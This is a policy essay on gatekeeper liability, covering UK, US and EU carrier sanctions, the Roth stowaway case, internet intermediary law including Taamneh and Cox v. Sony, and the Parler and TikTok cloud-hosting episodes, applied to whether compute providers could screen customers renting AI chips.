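The Home Office's guide for carriers, *Charging Procedures* (2026), says that the UK can charge airlines and shipping lines £2,000 for each passenger who arrives without a valid passport or similar document. The charge can also apply if a passenger lacks a required visa or electronic travel authorisation, the permission that many visitors who don't need a visa must get before they travel. A carrier isn't liable for a forged document unless the forgery was "reasonably apparent", meaning that a trained check-in agent could have spotted it with the naked eye in a brief but careful examination. If a passenger destroys their papers during the flight, the carrier may avoid the charge by proving that the passenger had the right ones at departure. Carriers can challenge a charge by objecting to the Home Office and appealing to a county court.

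American law sets the fine at $3,000 per passenger before adjustments for inflation. The statute (published on GovInfo) gives the carrier a defence if it didn't know, and couldn't have found out with reasonable diligence, that the passenger was a foreigner who needed a passport or visa. The government may also reduce or waive the fine if the carrier screened all its passengers by the official procedure.

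The EU's Directive 2001/51/EC requires fines to be dissuasive, effective and proportionate. According to EU Monitor, member states can set a maximum fine of at least €5,000 per passenger, a minimum fine of at least €3,000, or a lump sum for each infringement with a maximum of at least €500,000, regardless of the number of passengers. States may also seize vehicles or withdraw operating licences. Carriers have a right to defend themselves and to appeal, but the specific defences depend on national law.

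### Why the check-in desk works

Airlines meet Kraakman's conditions better than banks or auditors do. Fining travellers without papers would deter few of them, because many have little money and some are fleeing something much worse than a fine. The airline has no reason of its own to refuse them, since they pay the same fares as anyone else. Everyone who wants to board has to pass its staff, and competing airlines face the same fine, so a refused passenger gains little by trying another airline. The check also adds little work, because the agent already handles each passenger's passport.

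The agent mainly has to answer a yes-or-no question about a document. The Home Office doesn't expect a carrier to predict whether border officers will admit the passenger. If a physical visa is valid for entry, the carrier usually doesn't need to consider whether it is for a visit or for study.

American shipping lines once had to assess passengers' legal claims to exemption from immigration quotas, which takes far more skill than reading a visa. In a case under the Quota Act of 1921, reproduced on FindLaw, the Supreme Court sided with the government against a line whose passenger didn't qualify for an exemption. There was evidence that the line could have discovered this by questioning the passenger before sailing.

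### Letting the government answer

Even checking a document can be difficult. British rules on changing planes without a visa take up several pages, and whether a passenger qualifies may depend on when they last entered the United States or when their residence card was issued. A visa can also look valid after the government has cancelled it, and the Home Office's *Draft Authority to Carry Scheme 2021* (2021) acknowledges that a cancellation won't always be apparent to the carrier.

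The British government now does much of the checking itself. Before boarding, the carrier's system checks the passenger's details against Home Office records and receives a coded reply. The code 0A means that the passenger has permission to travel, and the carrier can use it as evidence against a later charge. Other codes mean that staff should look for a physical visa or other proof of permission. According to guidance reproduced by AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, no further immigration check is necessary after a positive reply, although staff must still make sure that the passport is genuine and belongs to the passenger. In doubtful cases, they can call border officers at any hour. The carrier may ignore the advice, but then it risks the charge.

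This divides the work sensibly, because the government holds the visa records and the airline sees the passenger in person. The system should reduce both wrongful boardings and wrongful refusals, since it can detect a cancelled visa and can also clear a passenger whose papers would have confused the agent.

It depends on complete records, however. The UK began full enforcement of the ETA requirement on 25 February 2026, and a September update to the Home Office's *Document checks and charges for carriers* (2024) gave 22 September as the date from which carriers could face penalties for passengers without one. British citizens can't get an ETA, and the country has no central register of its citizens. As a minister acknowledged in UK Parliament's *The Enforcement of Electronic Travel Authorisation* (2026), a British dual national travelling on their foreign passport therefore risks refusal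 at the desk, despite having the right to enter. For now, airlines may accept an expired British passport alongside the foreign one, but they don't have to.

### Refugees at the desk

People fleeing their own government often can't ask it for a passport, and the UK offers no visa for the purpose of claiming asylum. Airlines have little financial reason to give them the benefit of the doubt. If an airline makes £50 on a ticket and the charge is £2,000, it expects to lose money on any passenger with more than a 2.5% chance of triggering the charge. It is therefore financially better off refusing someone who is 95% likely to have valid papers. Having to cover the cost of a return flight would lower the threshold further.

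The Home Office may waive a charge if the passenger later receives refugee status. But the check-in agent can't predict that decision, and even if half of these passengers succeeded, the airline would still expect to lose £1,000 per passenger for the sake of £50. The Home Office will also normally waive the charge for someone who was in "imminent and self-evident danger" of death, had no reasonable way to get documents, and had no better destination than the UK, provided the carrier had no opportunity to consult the British authorities. Few carriers could meet that last condition now that border officers answer their calls day and night.

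A draft of the EU directive, published by the civil liberties group Statewatch (2000), would have dropped the fine if the country admitted the passenger for asylum. The final article, in the French text reproduced by Gisti (2001), provides only that the fines are without prejudice to governments' obligations towards people who seek protection. EU Monitor's summary treats this as a full exemption, but the wording doesn't guarantee that the carrier will avoid the fine. Statewatch's *Directive on carrier sanctions* (2000) had warned that the draft would make it harder for people to leave countries where they faced persecution. The European Parliament voted to reject the measure in March 2001, according to Statewatch's *Carrier sanctions*, but the member states' governments adopted it that June.

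American officials have been strict even when the carrier was plainly trying to help. In a decision published by the US Department of Justice, a boat owner who had fetched relatives from Cuba argued that the government had implicitly consented because it had not stopped other private boats from bringing refugees. The decision rejected the argument and left the fines in place.

Nobody knows how many refugees airlines turn away. The refusals happen abroad, and a person who never boards doesn't appear in the destination country's asylum figures. Small-boat crossings of the English Channel provide some indirect evidence. According to official figures cited in *An inspection of the Border Force operation to deter and detect clandestine entrants* (Bolt, 2025), 94% of people who have reached the UK by small boat since 2018 have an asylum claim on record. A scheduled flight would have been far safer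 and probably cheaper, so presumably many of them couldn't board one. But this doesn't separate the effect of the fines from that of the visa rules they enforce.

### Stowaways and the Roth case

The Immigration and Asylum Act 1999 applied a fixed penalty of £2,000 per stowaway to the people responsible for a vehicle, such as its driver and owner, even though lorry drivers have no check-in desk and stowaways hide from them. Insurance Times reports that one driver with 17 stowaways received a bill for £34,000. To avoid paying, a driver had to prove duress, or prove that he neither knew nor should have known about the stowaways, that he had an effective system for keeping them out, and that the system was working properly on that journey. Officials could detain the lorry if they thought the penalty might go unpaid, and sell it after 84 days.

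About 50 drivers and haulage companies challenged the scheme in *International Transport Roth v Home Secretary*. A blog post by hravillains, *International Transport Roth GmbH v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2014), describes three cases in which drivers who discovered stowaways on the motorway to London and called the police would have avoided a penalty if they had kept quiet.

In February 2002 the Court of Appeal ruled for the hauliers by two to one. According to Law Gazette's *Human rights law*, the majority thought the penalty was really criminal, since it was aimed at dishonest and careless people and was heavier than a normal civil penalty. This mattered because the European Convention on Human Rights gives defendants extra protection in criminal cases.

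Lord Justice Simon Brown thought the label made little difference. He accepted that the government urgently needed to stop stowaways, and that the scheme would fail if officials had to prove each driver's negligence. But he objected to the combination of rules. The driver had to prove his innocence, the penalty was large and ignored how far he was to blame, and the state could hold his lorry in the meantime. Lord Justice Jonathan Parker went further and held that reversing the burden of proof was itself an unjustified breach of the presumption of innocence. Both judges also found a violation of the hauliers' property rights. Because Parliament had fixed the amount, a court could decide whether a driver was liable but not how much he deserved to pay, so no independent tribunal determined his penalty.

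Lord Justice Laws dissented. He regarded the scheme as a civil measure to secure the border, an area in which judges should generally defer to Parliament. The solicitor Stephen Grosz, writing in the Law Gazette, agreed with the majority that the scheme was criminal, but thought that the fixed amount and the detention of vehicles concerned property rights rather than the right to a fair trial.

The court declared the scheme incompatible with the Convention. In British law, such a declaration leaves an Act in force until Parliament changes it. Parliament did so later that year, making the £2,000 a maximum and requiring officials to consult a code of practice when they set the amount. Hauliers can now appeal to a county court, which hears the whole case afresh and can reduce or cancel the penalty (Berry, 2026, *The Detention and Sale of Transporters in Carriers' Liability Civil Penalty Law*).

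### Heavier penalties and their limits

In February 2023 the government raised the scheme's maximum penalty to £10,000 per stowaway for each responsible person, and removed the defence of having an effective system, leaving only duress. It also created a penalty of up to £6,000 for an unsecured lorry, even an empty one. The Home Office's *Level of penalty* (2023) gives discounts for approved hauliers and for following the security rules, and reductions for people and small firms that can't afford to pay. In one of its examples, a driver with eight stowaways and an incomplete record of checks owes £48,000 before any such reduction.

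In 2024, the Court of Appeal considered the new rules in a case involving KLG Trucking. According to *Clandestine entrants*, an account by the law firm Kennedys, the court found that no breach of the security rules had been properly alleged against KLG. It cut the company's penalty from £36,000 to £18,000 but refused to cancel it. A haulier could therefore owe thousands of pounds without proven fault, which is close to strict liability.

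Bolt, the UK's chief inspector of borders, found that the Home Office lacked the staff to run this system fairly. Seemingly identical cases led to different penalties, and some hauliers learned of a penalty only months later, after they had deleted the evidence they needed. The department had recovered £10.1 million of the £36.5 million in penalties issued between January 2022 and early September 2024. Many drivers who reported stowaways were still penalised, as drivers had been in *Roth* more than twenty years earlier. The department's managers agreed that this made drivers less likely to report.

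Under the 2023 rules, an approved haulier that had followed all the security rules owed nothing, but its driver could still owe thousands of pounds. Backhouse Jones' *Border Force fines reduced to zero for accredited, compliant hauliers* (2026) explains that since 1 January 2026 drivers have been able to rely on their employer's approval and also owe nothing if they prove full compliance. Smith (2026), writing on behalf of the hauliers' trade association in *Home Office rules offer route to £0 clandestine fines*, warns that others can still face the £10,000 maximum.

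It is hard to tell whether the penalties prevent illegal entry. Border staff and their partners detected more than 56,000 stowaways at three crossing points in northern France in 2016 and about 5,000 in 2024. But the government imposed no penalties between July 2016 and an inspection in 2018, so penalties can't explain the early part of the fall. New fences, the closure of a large migrant camp at Calais and the drop in traffic during the pandemic are more likely causes.

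Many Home Office officials believe that tighter port security pushed people into small boats. Bolt's inspectors tested for a link by checking whether attempts to enter by lorry rose in seasons when bad weather kept boats ashore. They saw some sign of this in 2023 but not in 2022 or 2024, and concluded there was no clear evidence of a direct relationship. The two routes may attract different people, since nearly everyone who arrives by boat claims asylum, while some stowaways hope to stay hidden. Bolt still expected a lasting fall in boat crossings to send some people back to lorries.

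### Checking a name and judging a purpose

Where the law bars particular companies from renting chips, a compute provider could work much like an airline. It would send the customer's name to an agency, receive a yes or no, and face no penalty for relying on the answer. It would still have to confirm who the customer was, which is harder than comparing a passenger's face with a photograph. The Singapore company's registration papers could be genuine even if a barred company owned it through three others.

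The effectiveness of a check also depends on whether the agency lists who is permitted or who is barred. An airline checks that a traveller has permission, so it refuses to board anyone with no record. A cloud provider that checks only a list of barred companies would accept a shell company registered last week. Requiring permission would close that gap, but every lawful customer would then need approval in advance, which is probably tolerable only for very large contracts.

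Neither list shows what the customer will do with the chips. Airlines don't have to judge a traveller's purpose, because a border officer can question the traveller on arrival. Nobody questions the customer when a training run begins, and how much the provider can learn depends on the service it sells. A provider that had to pay for any forbidden use would often, like the lorry driver, be penalised for something a stranger had deliberately hidden. If lawmakers choose that rule anyway, they should at least not penalise a provider for misuse that it discovers and reports itself.

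## Internet intermediaries: notice, takedown and limits on secondary liability

Like hauliers, companies that carry or store other people's data handle far more than they can inspect, and users who break the law often try to hide it. But lawmakers have treated these companies much more leniently. Since the 1990s, legislation on internet companies has mostly set out when they are not liable for what their users do. In two recent cases, the US Supreme Court has limited the liability that remained.

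### Immunity, takedown and the European rule

Section 230, which the US Congress passed in 1996, is the most generous of these laws. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provides. If a user posts a lie about a neighbour, the neighbour can sue the user but not the website. Sharp-Wasserman (2018), in *Section 230(c)(1) of the Communications Decency Act and the Common Law*, notes that courts have applied the law to cases about housing discrimination, false advertising and human trafficking as well as defamation. The immunity continues even after the service receives notice, according to a 2007 federal appeals decision cited in the law review article *Collateral Censorship*.

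Section 230 doesn't cover intellectual property, so copyright has a separate rule, Section 512 of the US Copyright Act, added in 1998. A copyright owner sends the host a notice identifying the infringing material, and the host removes it promptly. The user can object with a counter-notice. The host must also have a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), these steps are optional. A host that follows them has a safe harbour. Ignoring them forfeits that protection but doesn't automatically make the host liable.

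The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 uses a knowledge standard and applies to illegal material of every kind. A host isn't liable for material it stores if it doesn't know that the material is illegal and removes it promptly once it finds out. In a suit for damages, the host also loses this protection if it knew of facts that made the illegality apparent. Hosts can't easily stay ignorant, because they must let people report illegal material and a sufficiently precise report can count as knowledge. They must also give reasons to users whose material they remove. But governments can't impose a general duty on hosts to monitor what they store or to search for illegal activity.

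All three laws can protect a cloud host that stores a customer's website or files, and the preamble to the European Act names cloud computing as an example of hosting. It is much less clear that they cover the rental of computing power. Someone harmed by a model trained on rented chips would be complaining about a calculation, not about anything the provider published or copied. The provider could reply that the training data and the finished model are information it stored for a customer. A European court might accept that, but the argument is weaker under Section 230 because the claim wouldn't treat the provider as a publisher. Section 230 also doesn't affect federal criminal law, so it wouldn't protect a provider from prosecution for violating export controls.

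The European ban on general monitoring could matter more to compute providers than the liability rule. A national parliament could probably still require providers to check who their customers are, but not to search everything those customers store. Privacy law also limits monitoring.

### The argument for liability without fault

Both American laws rest largely on the idea that an internet company is too passive to be at fault. In *The Promise of Internet Intermediary Liability*, Mann and Belzley (2005) argue that liability should depend instead on who can prevent the wrong most cheaply, as Calabresi proposed for accidents. They think the internet has made that party more likely to be an intermediary, because the intermediary behind a large class of transactions is easier to identify, monitoring users costs intermediaries less, and users are more often anonymous, which makes punishing them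 less effective.

Where an intermediary can feasibly control the misconduct, Mann and Belzley suggest that lawmakers consider ordinary liability for damages, a takedown duty, or a "hot list" of people whom the intermediary must not serve. They don't favour any one of these in general, because each burdens innocent users and the best choice depends on the type of misconduct and the technology.

Mann and Belzley reach different conclusions for different types of company. Payment firms look like good gatekeepers because there are few of them and an illegal business that loses its card payments can't easily find a replacement. Liability does less good where users can exchange files directly, without going through a company that could stop them. For viruses and hacking, they doubt that liability would add much, since the market already gives intermediaries good reason to work on security. That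 reasoning applies only partly to compute, because a provider has good reason to protect its own network but much less to protect a stranger whom one of its customers attacks.

Payment firms proved able to act against internet gambling, child pornography and illegal sales of drugs and tobacco, as MacCarthy (2010) describes in *What Payment Intermediaries Are Doing About Online Liability and Why It Matters*. But MacCarthy, a former senior vice president at Visa, rejects the cheapest-avoider test as a basis for liability. MacCarthy argues that lawmakers should first establish that the market has failed, then weigh all the costs and benefits, and ask whether it is fair to make the company pay. The point about costs is sound, even if a former Visa executive might be expected to make it. Preventing a wrong can cost more than it is worth, even when the party that can do so most cheaply is held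 responsible.

### The free-speech objection

A government that wants to suppress a message on the internet often can't find the speaker, or finds that the speaker is abroad. But the message has to pass through a chain of private companies, including the host, the access provider and the search engine, and the government needs only one of them to give in to pressure. In *Censorship by Proxy*, Kreimer (2006) calls these companies "proxy censors" and compares the method to that of the McCarthy era, when American officials used private employers and businesses to punish dissent. Kreimer doubts that market forces will correct the problem, and names Mann and Belzley among the scholars who have welcomed this kind of control too readily.

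A host that fears liability will also remove pages that are probably lawful. Readers bear part of the loss, and they have no contract with the host and may never know that a page existed.

American courts have sometimes accepted this objection. In 2004, a federal court struck down a Pennsylvania law that required internet access providers to block child pornography sites, because the law violated the First Amendment. The objection has less force against a duty to check who is renting thousands of chips, since that duty doesn't depend on what the customer says. It would regain its force if the law required providers to judge what a model might output once trained.

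### What happened to takedown notices

The best evidence on mistaken removals comes from copyright. In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016) studied takedown requests from an archive to which Google and a few other companies send the requests they receive. The archive held 108,331,663 requests from May to October 2013, nearly all of them about Google's web search. A team with legal training examined a random sample of 1,826 by hand.

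They found that 28.4% of the requests raised a substantive question about their validity, which would mean about 31 million in the whole archive. One request in 25 targeted material that plainly didn't match the work the sender said was infringed. One sender, looking for a song by the singer Usher, reported the film *House of Usher*. About one request in 14 involved possible fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission.

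The researchers also examined 1,732 requests about Google's image search, which came mostly from individuals and small businesses. Of these, 70.2% were questionable. More than half of all the requests came from one person with invalid claims, but even without that person's requests, 36.8% were questionable.

A questionable request may still be valid. A court might have rejected the fair use defence, and some of the doubts were about whether the notice described the work clearly enough. Google also helped fund the study, and Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* objects that a sample of notices to Google can't show that 30% of all notices are faulty. The researchers warn against extending their figures to other companies. But in the 26% of cases where the reported material had disappeared, they generally gave senders the benefit of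 the doubt and assumed that the request had been justified. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2021), which keeps a list of such studies, notes that many of their authors have a particular interest in free expression, and that there is less research on hosts that fail to remove illegal material.

Google seldom caught the mistakes and was acting on 97.5% of requests at the time, according to TorrentFreak's *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are "Questionable"*. Urban and colleagues also surveyed and interviewed nearly three dozen service providers and senders of notices. Most of the providers still received few notices and had staff read them, but the largest ones processed them automatically. Providers said that users rarely sent counter-notices, and many would rather remove too much than risk the company over a dispute that mattered little to it.

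The number of takedown requests has since grown greatly. Google Search processed more than five billion in 2025, according to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA "Bot War"*, and one company sent 3.2 billion of them. Google removed about 54% of the reported links. Another 35% weren't in its index yet, so it blocked them in advance, and 8% were duplicates. It took no action on about 3%. Nobody has published a hand-checked sample of these newer requests as large as the 2016 study's, so the current error rate is unknown.

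Error rates seem to depend considerably on who can complain. YouTube, which Google owns, limits its automated system to vetted rights holders, who made 2.2 billion claims in 2024, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*. Anyone can use its public form, and more than 6% of the videos reported that way were likely targets of abusive requests, according to Google's *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report*.

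Takedown works only because copyright owners can search the public internet for their own songs and films, but almost nobody outside a data centre can see a training run inside it. Notices might help with cyberattacks, since the victim can often see which address an attack is coming from. A victim of secret AI development would usually have nothing to report until the model was in use.

### Twitter v. Taamneh

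Without a statute that makes a gatekeeper liable, a victim must rely on general rules about helping a wrongdoer. The Supreme Court considered those rules in 2023, in a case about a man named Alassaf, killed by a member of the terrorist group ISIS at a nightclub in Turkey. American law lets victims of international terrorism sue anyone who aids and abets it by "knowingly providing substantial assistance". According to Willamette Law Online's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), his family sued Facebook, Google and Twitter, alleging that the companies knew ISIS was using their services to recruit members and raise money. A federal appeals court allowed the claim to proceed.

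On 18 May 2023, the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim that the companies had aided an ISIS attack. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2023), the Court read the statute as requiring conscious, voluntary and culpable participation in another person's wrong. As Justice Sonia Sotomayor later explained in a separate opinion in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), an aider must do something with the intention of helping the wrong succeed. Failing to find and remove ISIS accounts wasn't enough, because the companies had given ISIS no special treatment and the link between their services and the attack was too remote.

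The Court disposed of a companion case, *Gonzalez v. Google*, on the same ground. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* notes that the Court thereby avoided the Section 230 question it had agreed to hear.

In 2025 the Court applied the same test to gun manufacturers and ruled against Mexico, which had sued them for aiding illegal sales to drug cartels. The Court had little doubt that the manufacturers knew some such sales took place. But the manufacturers sold to distributors they didn't control, and Mexico hadn't plausibly alleged that they knew which dealers were supplying the cartels.

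### Cox v. Sony

Cox received far more specific warnings than Twitter did. It provides internet access to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a company working for Sony and other music publishers sent Cox 163,148 notices, each identifying a Cox connection that someone had used to share music illegally. Cox sent warnings and suspended accounts, and it could terminate a subscriber's service after 13 notices. In that period it terminated 32 subscribers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox said its warnings and suspensions had stopped 98% of the infringement it knew about.

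Cox couldn't use the Section 512 safe harbour, because a court had already found its policy on repeat infringers inadequate. A jury held it liable for infringing 10,017 works and awarded $1 billion, or about $100,000 per work. An appeals court threw out the award and part of the verdict, but agreed that Cox was liable for supplying a service to people it knew would use it to infringe.

The Supreme Court reversed that decision on 25 March 2026. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a provider is liable for contributing to a user's infringement only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A copyright owner can prove this intent only by showing that the provider induced infringement or sold a service tailored to it, meaning one with no substantial lawful use. The file-sharing company Grokster induced infringement by promoting its software as a tool for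 copying music. In 1984 the Court ruled that Sony's Betamax video recorder had a substantial lawful use, since people could record a programme to watch later. Internet access also has lawful uses, and Cox had discouraged infringement.

Thomas gave a broader reason for stopping there, which was that the Copyright Act doesn't mention liability for another person's infringement, and Congress normally says so when it wants to create such liability. He cited in support the 1994 decision that ended private lawsuits against people who merely aided a securities fraud. Sony objected that Section 512 would be pointless if providers were never liable for serving known infringers. Thomas answered that the section creates only defences, and that a provider's failure to qualify for one doesn't make it liable.

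All nine justices agreed that Cox should win, but Sotomayor and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson rejected the majority's rule. Sotomayor wrote that under this rule, a provider would not be liable for connecting a customer who told it that a competitor had cut him off for piracy. She would have kept liability for aiding and abetting, under which a court can sometimes infer intent from knowledge. For example, someone who hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot a person, can be liable without wanting anyone shot. But Cox could learn from a notice only which connection had been used to infringe, not who in the household, or in a university residence with hundreds of students, had infringed.

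### Whether a court would hold a compute provider liable

*Cox* is a copyright decision, so it doesn't settle other claims against a compute provider, but courts may still apply its reasoning more widely. The law firm McCarter & English's *Music Industry Is Singing the Blues After Court Rules for Cox* predicts that it will help other general-purpose services, such as online marketplaces. The Congressional Research Service thinks it will make copyright claims harder to win against companies whose AI tools some users misuse. *Taamneh* interpreted a terrorism statute, but it took its test from the common law, the rules judges have developed case by case. State courts don't have to use that test for state-law claims, though many will probably find it persuasive.

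Under that test, a provider that rents the Singapore company the same chips it offers other customers, on the same terms, would very likely not be liable, even if it had general reasons for suspicion. An owner that rents out its chips through a reseller would be even less likely to be liable, because it would resemble the gun manufacturers who sold through distributors.

The provider's position would be worse if it knew the customer's plan. A $26 million contract involves a named customer and months of negotiation, so the provider might have the knowledge that Cox lacked. If the customer told the sales team that it meant to train a model for a forbidden purpose, and engineers then adapted the machines for it, a court could find both knowledge and special treatment. The majority's rule may block even this argument in copyright cases, since Holland & Knight (2026) reads *Cox* as potentially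 ending aiding and abetting claims in that field. The argument remains open in other areas of law, but it mainly threatens providers that ask questions and keep records of the answers.

Copyright law also imposes vicarious liability on a defendant that profits directly from infringement and has the right and ability to supervise the infringer. Cox escaped it because subscribers paid a flat monthly fee whatever they did online. A compute provider charges by the chip-hour, so it earns more the longer a forbidden run lasts, but it would earn the same from a lawful run of equal length. A firm that rents out bare machines also has little ability to supervise what happens on them.

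A victim could also sue for negligence, arguing that a careful provider would have screened the customer. But American courts are generally reluctant to make one person protect strangers from another's deliberate wrongdoing unless there is some special relationship between them. A breach of export controls may have no victim who could sue.

A general duty to screen customers will therefore have to come from legislators or from agencies with statutory authority. Congress can impose one expressly, as it did for companies that host or distribute TikTok, but it would also have to attach a penalty. Sotomayor warned that *Cox* leaves access providers with no reason to follow Section 512, because they no longer face the liability it protects them from. A safe harbour for compute providers that screen their customers would likewise give them no reason to screen unless another law made providers that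 don't screen liable.

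## Cloud hosts that cut off customers: Parler, TikTok and an Israeli military unit

After *Taamneh* and *Cox*, an American host will rarely owe damages for continuing to serve a customer, but it is still free to cut one off. Amazon cut off Parler and Microsoft cut off an Israeli military unit, although no law required either company to act. Congress did order hosts to stop serving TikTok, with enormous penalties for disobeying, but they were serving it again within a day of the deadline.

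### Parler

Parler, a social network with very little moderation, grew quickly around the 2020 US presidential election and ran on servers rented from AWS. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021) summarizes each side's account of the break between them. AWS said it had received reports that Parler was leaving up posts that encouraged violence, and that it had raised the problem with Parler repeatedly over several weeks. Parler said AWS had seemed keen to do more business with it.

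Supporters of President Trump attacked the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. On 9 January AWS emailed Parler that it would suspend the account at 11:59 p.m. the next day. AWS said Parler had no effective way of complying with its terms and posed "a very real risk to public safety". AWS cut off service on the night of 10 January, and the site went down immediately.

AWS could find the posts without looking at anything private, since Parler's users had published them and other people could report them. Parler admitted to a backlog of 26,000 posts that potentially encouraged violence. AWS probably dropped Parler because the riot made the danger look much more serious and made Parler an embarrassing customer. Fear of liability probably didn't drive the decision, because Section 230 would have protected AWS from most lawsuits over what Parler's users wrote.

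Parler sued the next morning and asked the court to order AWS to restore the service. It argued that its contract gave it 30 days to fix any breach. But the next clause let AWS end the contract immediately if it had grounds to suspend the customer, and one of those grounds was a finding by AWS that the customer had breached the contract. AWS's rules also prohibited "otherwise objectionable" content, which could cover something on almost any site that publishes its users' posts. Parler also alleged a conspiracy to help Twitter, but it had no evidence of one, and AWS didn't yet host Twitter's main feed.

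Judge Barbara Rothstein refused the request on 21 January. She found Parler unlikely to win on any of its claims, and found that the public interest didn't favour making AWS host incitement to violence. Parler made no free-speech claim, because the First Amendment restrains governments, not private companies. If AWS's contract is typical, hosts already have all the legal power they need to act as gatekeepers, and a liability law would only give them a reason to use it. Customers have much less protection. Parler got a hearing within days but was offline the whole time.

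On the day of the ruling, Parler had only a bare-bones web page that relied on a Russian-owned service, according to *Parler loses early legal battle* (Rosenblatt, 2021). The network returned on 15 February, five weeks after the cut-off, with SkySilk, a small American host. Apple and Google had removed Parler's app from their stores at about the same time as AWS acted, so it is hard to say how much of the damage came from the loss of its servers.

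The cut-off was also blunt. AWS took down the whole network, which claimed 15 million accounts. It could not remove just the 26,000 posts in the backlog, because AWS supplied the machines and Parler ran the software.

### The TikTok law and its penalties

In April 2024, the U.S. Congress passed *Public Law 118-50* (2024), which made it unlawful to host or distribute certain apps controlled by a "foreign adversary". The law lists TikTok, the video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, by name, so TikTok's hosts had nothing to detect. Its definition of hosting expressly includes cloud hosting. Hosts and app stores had 270 days, until 19 January 2025, to stop serving the app unless ByteDance sold its American operation. The ban covers only services carried out within US borders, so a host whose machines are abroad may fall outside it.

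The maximum penalty is $5,000 for each US user who reaches the app because of the violation. TikTok had 170 million US users, so a host that kept all of them connected could owe up to $850 billion. A host responsible for one user in a thousand could owe up to $850 million.

On 17 January 2025, two days before the deadline, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) that the law was constitutional as it applied to TikTok. The Court accepted that an effective ban would burden the speech of 170 million people. But it found that the law aimed to prevent China from collecting those people's data, not to restrict what they said, and that this aim was enough to justify it. The justices stressed that their decision was narrow, but it should help to defend a rule barring foreign-controlled companies from renting AI chips, since such a rule would restrict far less speech.

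### Fourteen hours offline

TikTok went dark in the United States on the evening of 18 January, by its own choice, according to Fortune (2025). Removal from the app stores would have left the app working on phones that already had it, though it would have gradually worked less well without updates. The hosts mattered more to the timing of its return. According to *TikTok is back online in the U.S.* (Allyn and Kim, 2025), outgoing officials had said they would leave enforcement to the next administration, but the hosting companies weren't confident that this protected them. On 19 January, the day before he took office, Donald Trump promised on social media to pause the law and shield the companies. Soon after his promise, Oracle and Akamai, two of TikTok's suppliers, restored the service, which had been down for about 14 hours.

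The best measurements of the shutdown come from the internet company Cloudflare. Tomé, in *The fall and rise of TikTok (traffic)*, counted the requests that devices sent to Cloudflare to look up the addresses of TikTok and ByteDance's other services. These fell by as much as 85% compared with the week before, almost as soon as the shutdown began. They recovered more slowly, and were still 12% down at noon on 20 January and 7% down at midnight. These figures show how fast a service disappears when its operator shuts it down, which is probably close to what would happen if every host cut it off at once. They don't show what would happen if only one host did. Traffic from ByteDance's own network to Cloudflare stayed about 80% below its earlier level even after the app came back, and Tomé suggests that ByteDance may have found other ways to carry it.

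Lookups for alternatives to TikTok on 19 January were nearly four times the number a week earlier, driven by RedNote, another Chinese app. If the worry was Chinese access to Americans' data, some of the problem had moved to another app. The law would have covered RedNote only if the president had designated it through a separate process.

### A penalty nobody will collect

The law allowed the president to delay the deadline once, for up to 90 days, if he certified to Congress that a sale was under way and binding agreements were in place. On his first day in office, Trump instead ordered the Attorney General not to enforce the law for 75 days. The Congressional Research Service's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) notes that his order did not include this certification. He then postponed enforcement repeatedly. Apple and Google, which had not restored the app in January, put it back in their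 stores in February.

The companies wanted the promise in writing. Jacobin's *Big Tech Quietly Demanded Immunity for Working With TikTok* (2026) reports that Apple, Google and other firms privately asked the administration to assure them that it wouldn't prosecute. 9to5Mac's *This is the letter Donald Trump sent Apple* reproduces one of the resulting letters, dated 5 April 2025, in which Attorney General Pam Bondi told Apple that it had broken no law and owed nothing. She also wrote that the Justice Department was "irrevocably relinquishing" any claims against Apple for the period covered. The department released its letters that July after a Freedom of Information Act request. *Justice Department Releases Letters Concerning PAFACAA Enforcement* (Rozenshtein, 2025) lists Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Akamai among the ten recipients.

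The letters may offer little protection in court. Rozenshtein, the law professor who co-wrote *Mapping AI Policy*, had warned in *Trump's TikTok Executive Order and the Limits of Executive Non-Enforcement* (2025) that courts rarely protect defendants who rely on such promises. When the letters came out, he argued in *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok* (2025) that they probably wouldn't bind a later administration. He also rejected Bondi's claim that the law contains an implied exception for the president's foreign-affairs powers, because the only delay it allows is the 90-day extension.

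The $850 billion threat did not keep the hosts away, perhaps because they thought they were unlikely to have to pay. Suppose a host is worth $50 billion and makes $200 million a year from TikTok. It can't lose more than it is worth, so the other $800 billion adds nothing to the threat. It should refuse TikTok if it sees more than a 0.4% chance of losing everything. Under a government determined to enforce the law, it would refuse immediately. Once the president has promised not to enforce it, the host has only a later government to fear. The government told the Supreme Court that it has five years to sue over a violation. The next president takes office in January 2029, which leaves between one and two years to sue over what the hosts did in 2025, and that government would first have to overcome the letters. A host could reasonably put the chance of all this below 0.4%, especially as a court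 may set the penalty far below the maximum. It might also have thought it unwise to refuse a customer that the president wanted online.

The design of the law made this easier. Only the Attorney General can enforce it, and although the text says that the Attorney General "shall" pursue violations, nobody can easily compel that. A court would consider the president's order only if someone it had injured sued. Senator Tom Cotton warned that hosts might also face legal action from shareholders and state attorneys general under other laws, and one shareholder sued Google's parent company for records about the decision to restore the app. That is a much weaker threat than the penalty itself. A duty on compute providers with a single enforcer would have the same weakness. BIS's AI Diffusion Rule lost its force in much the same way.

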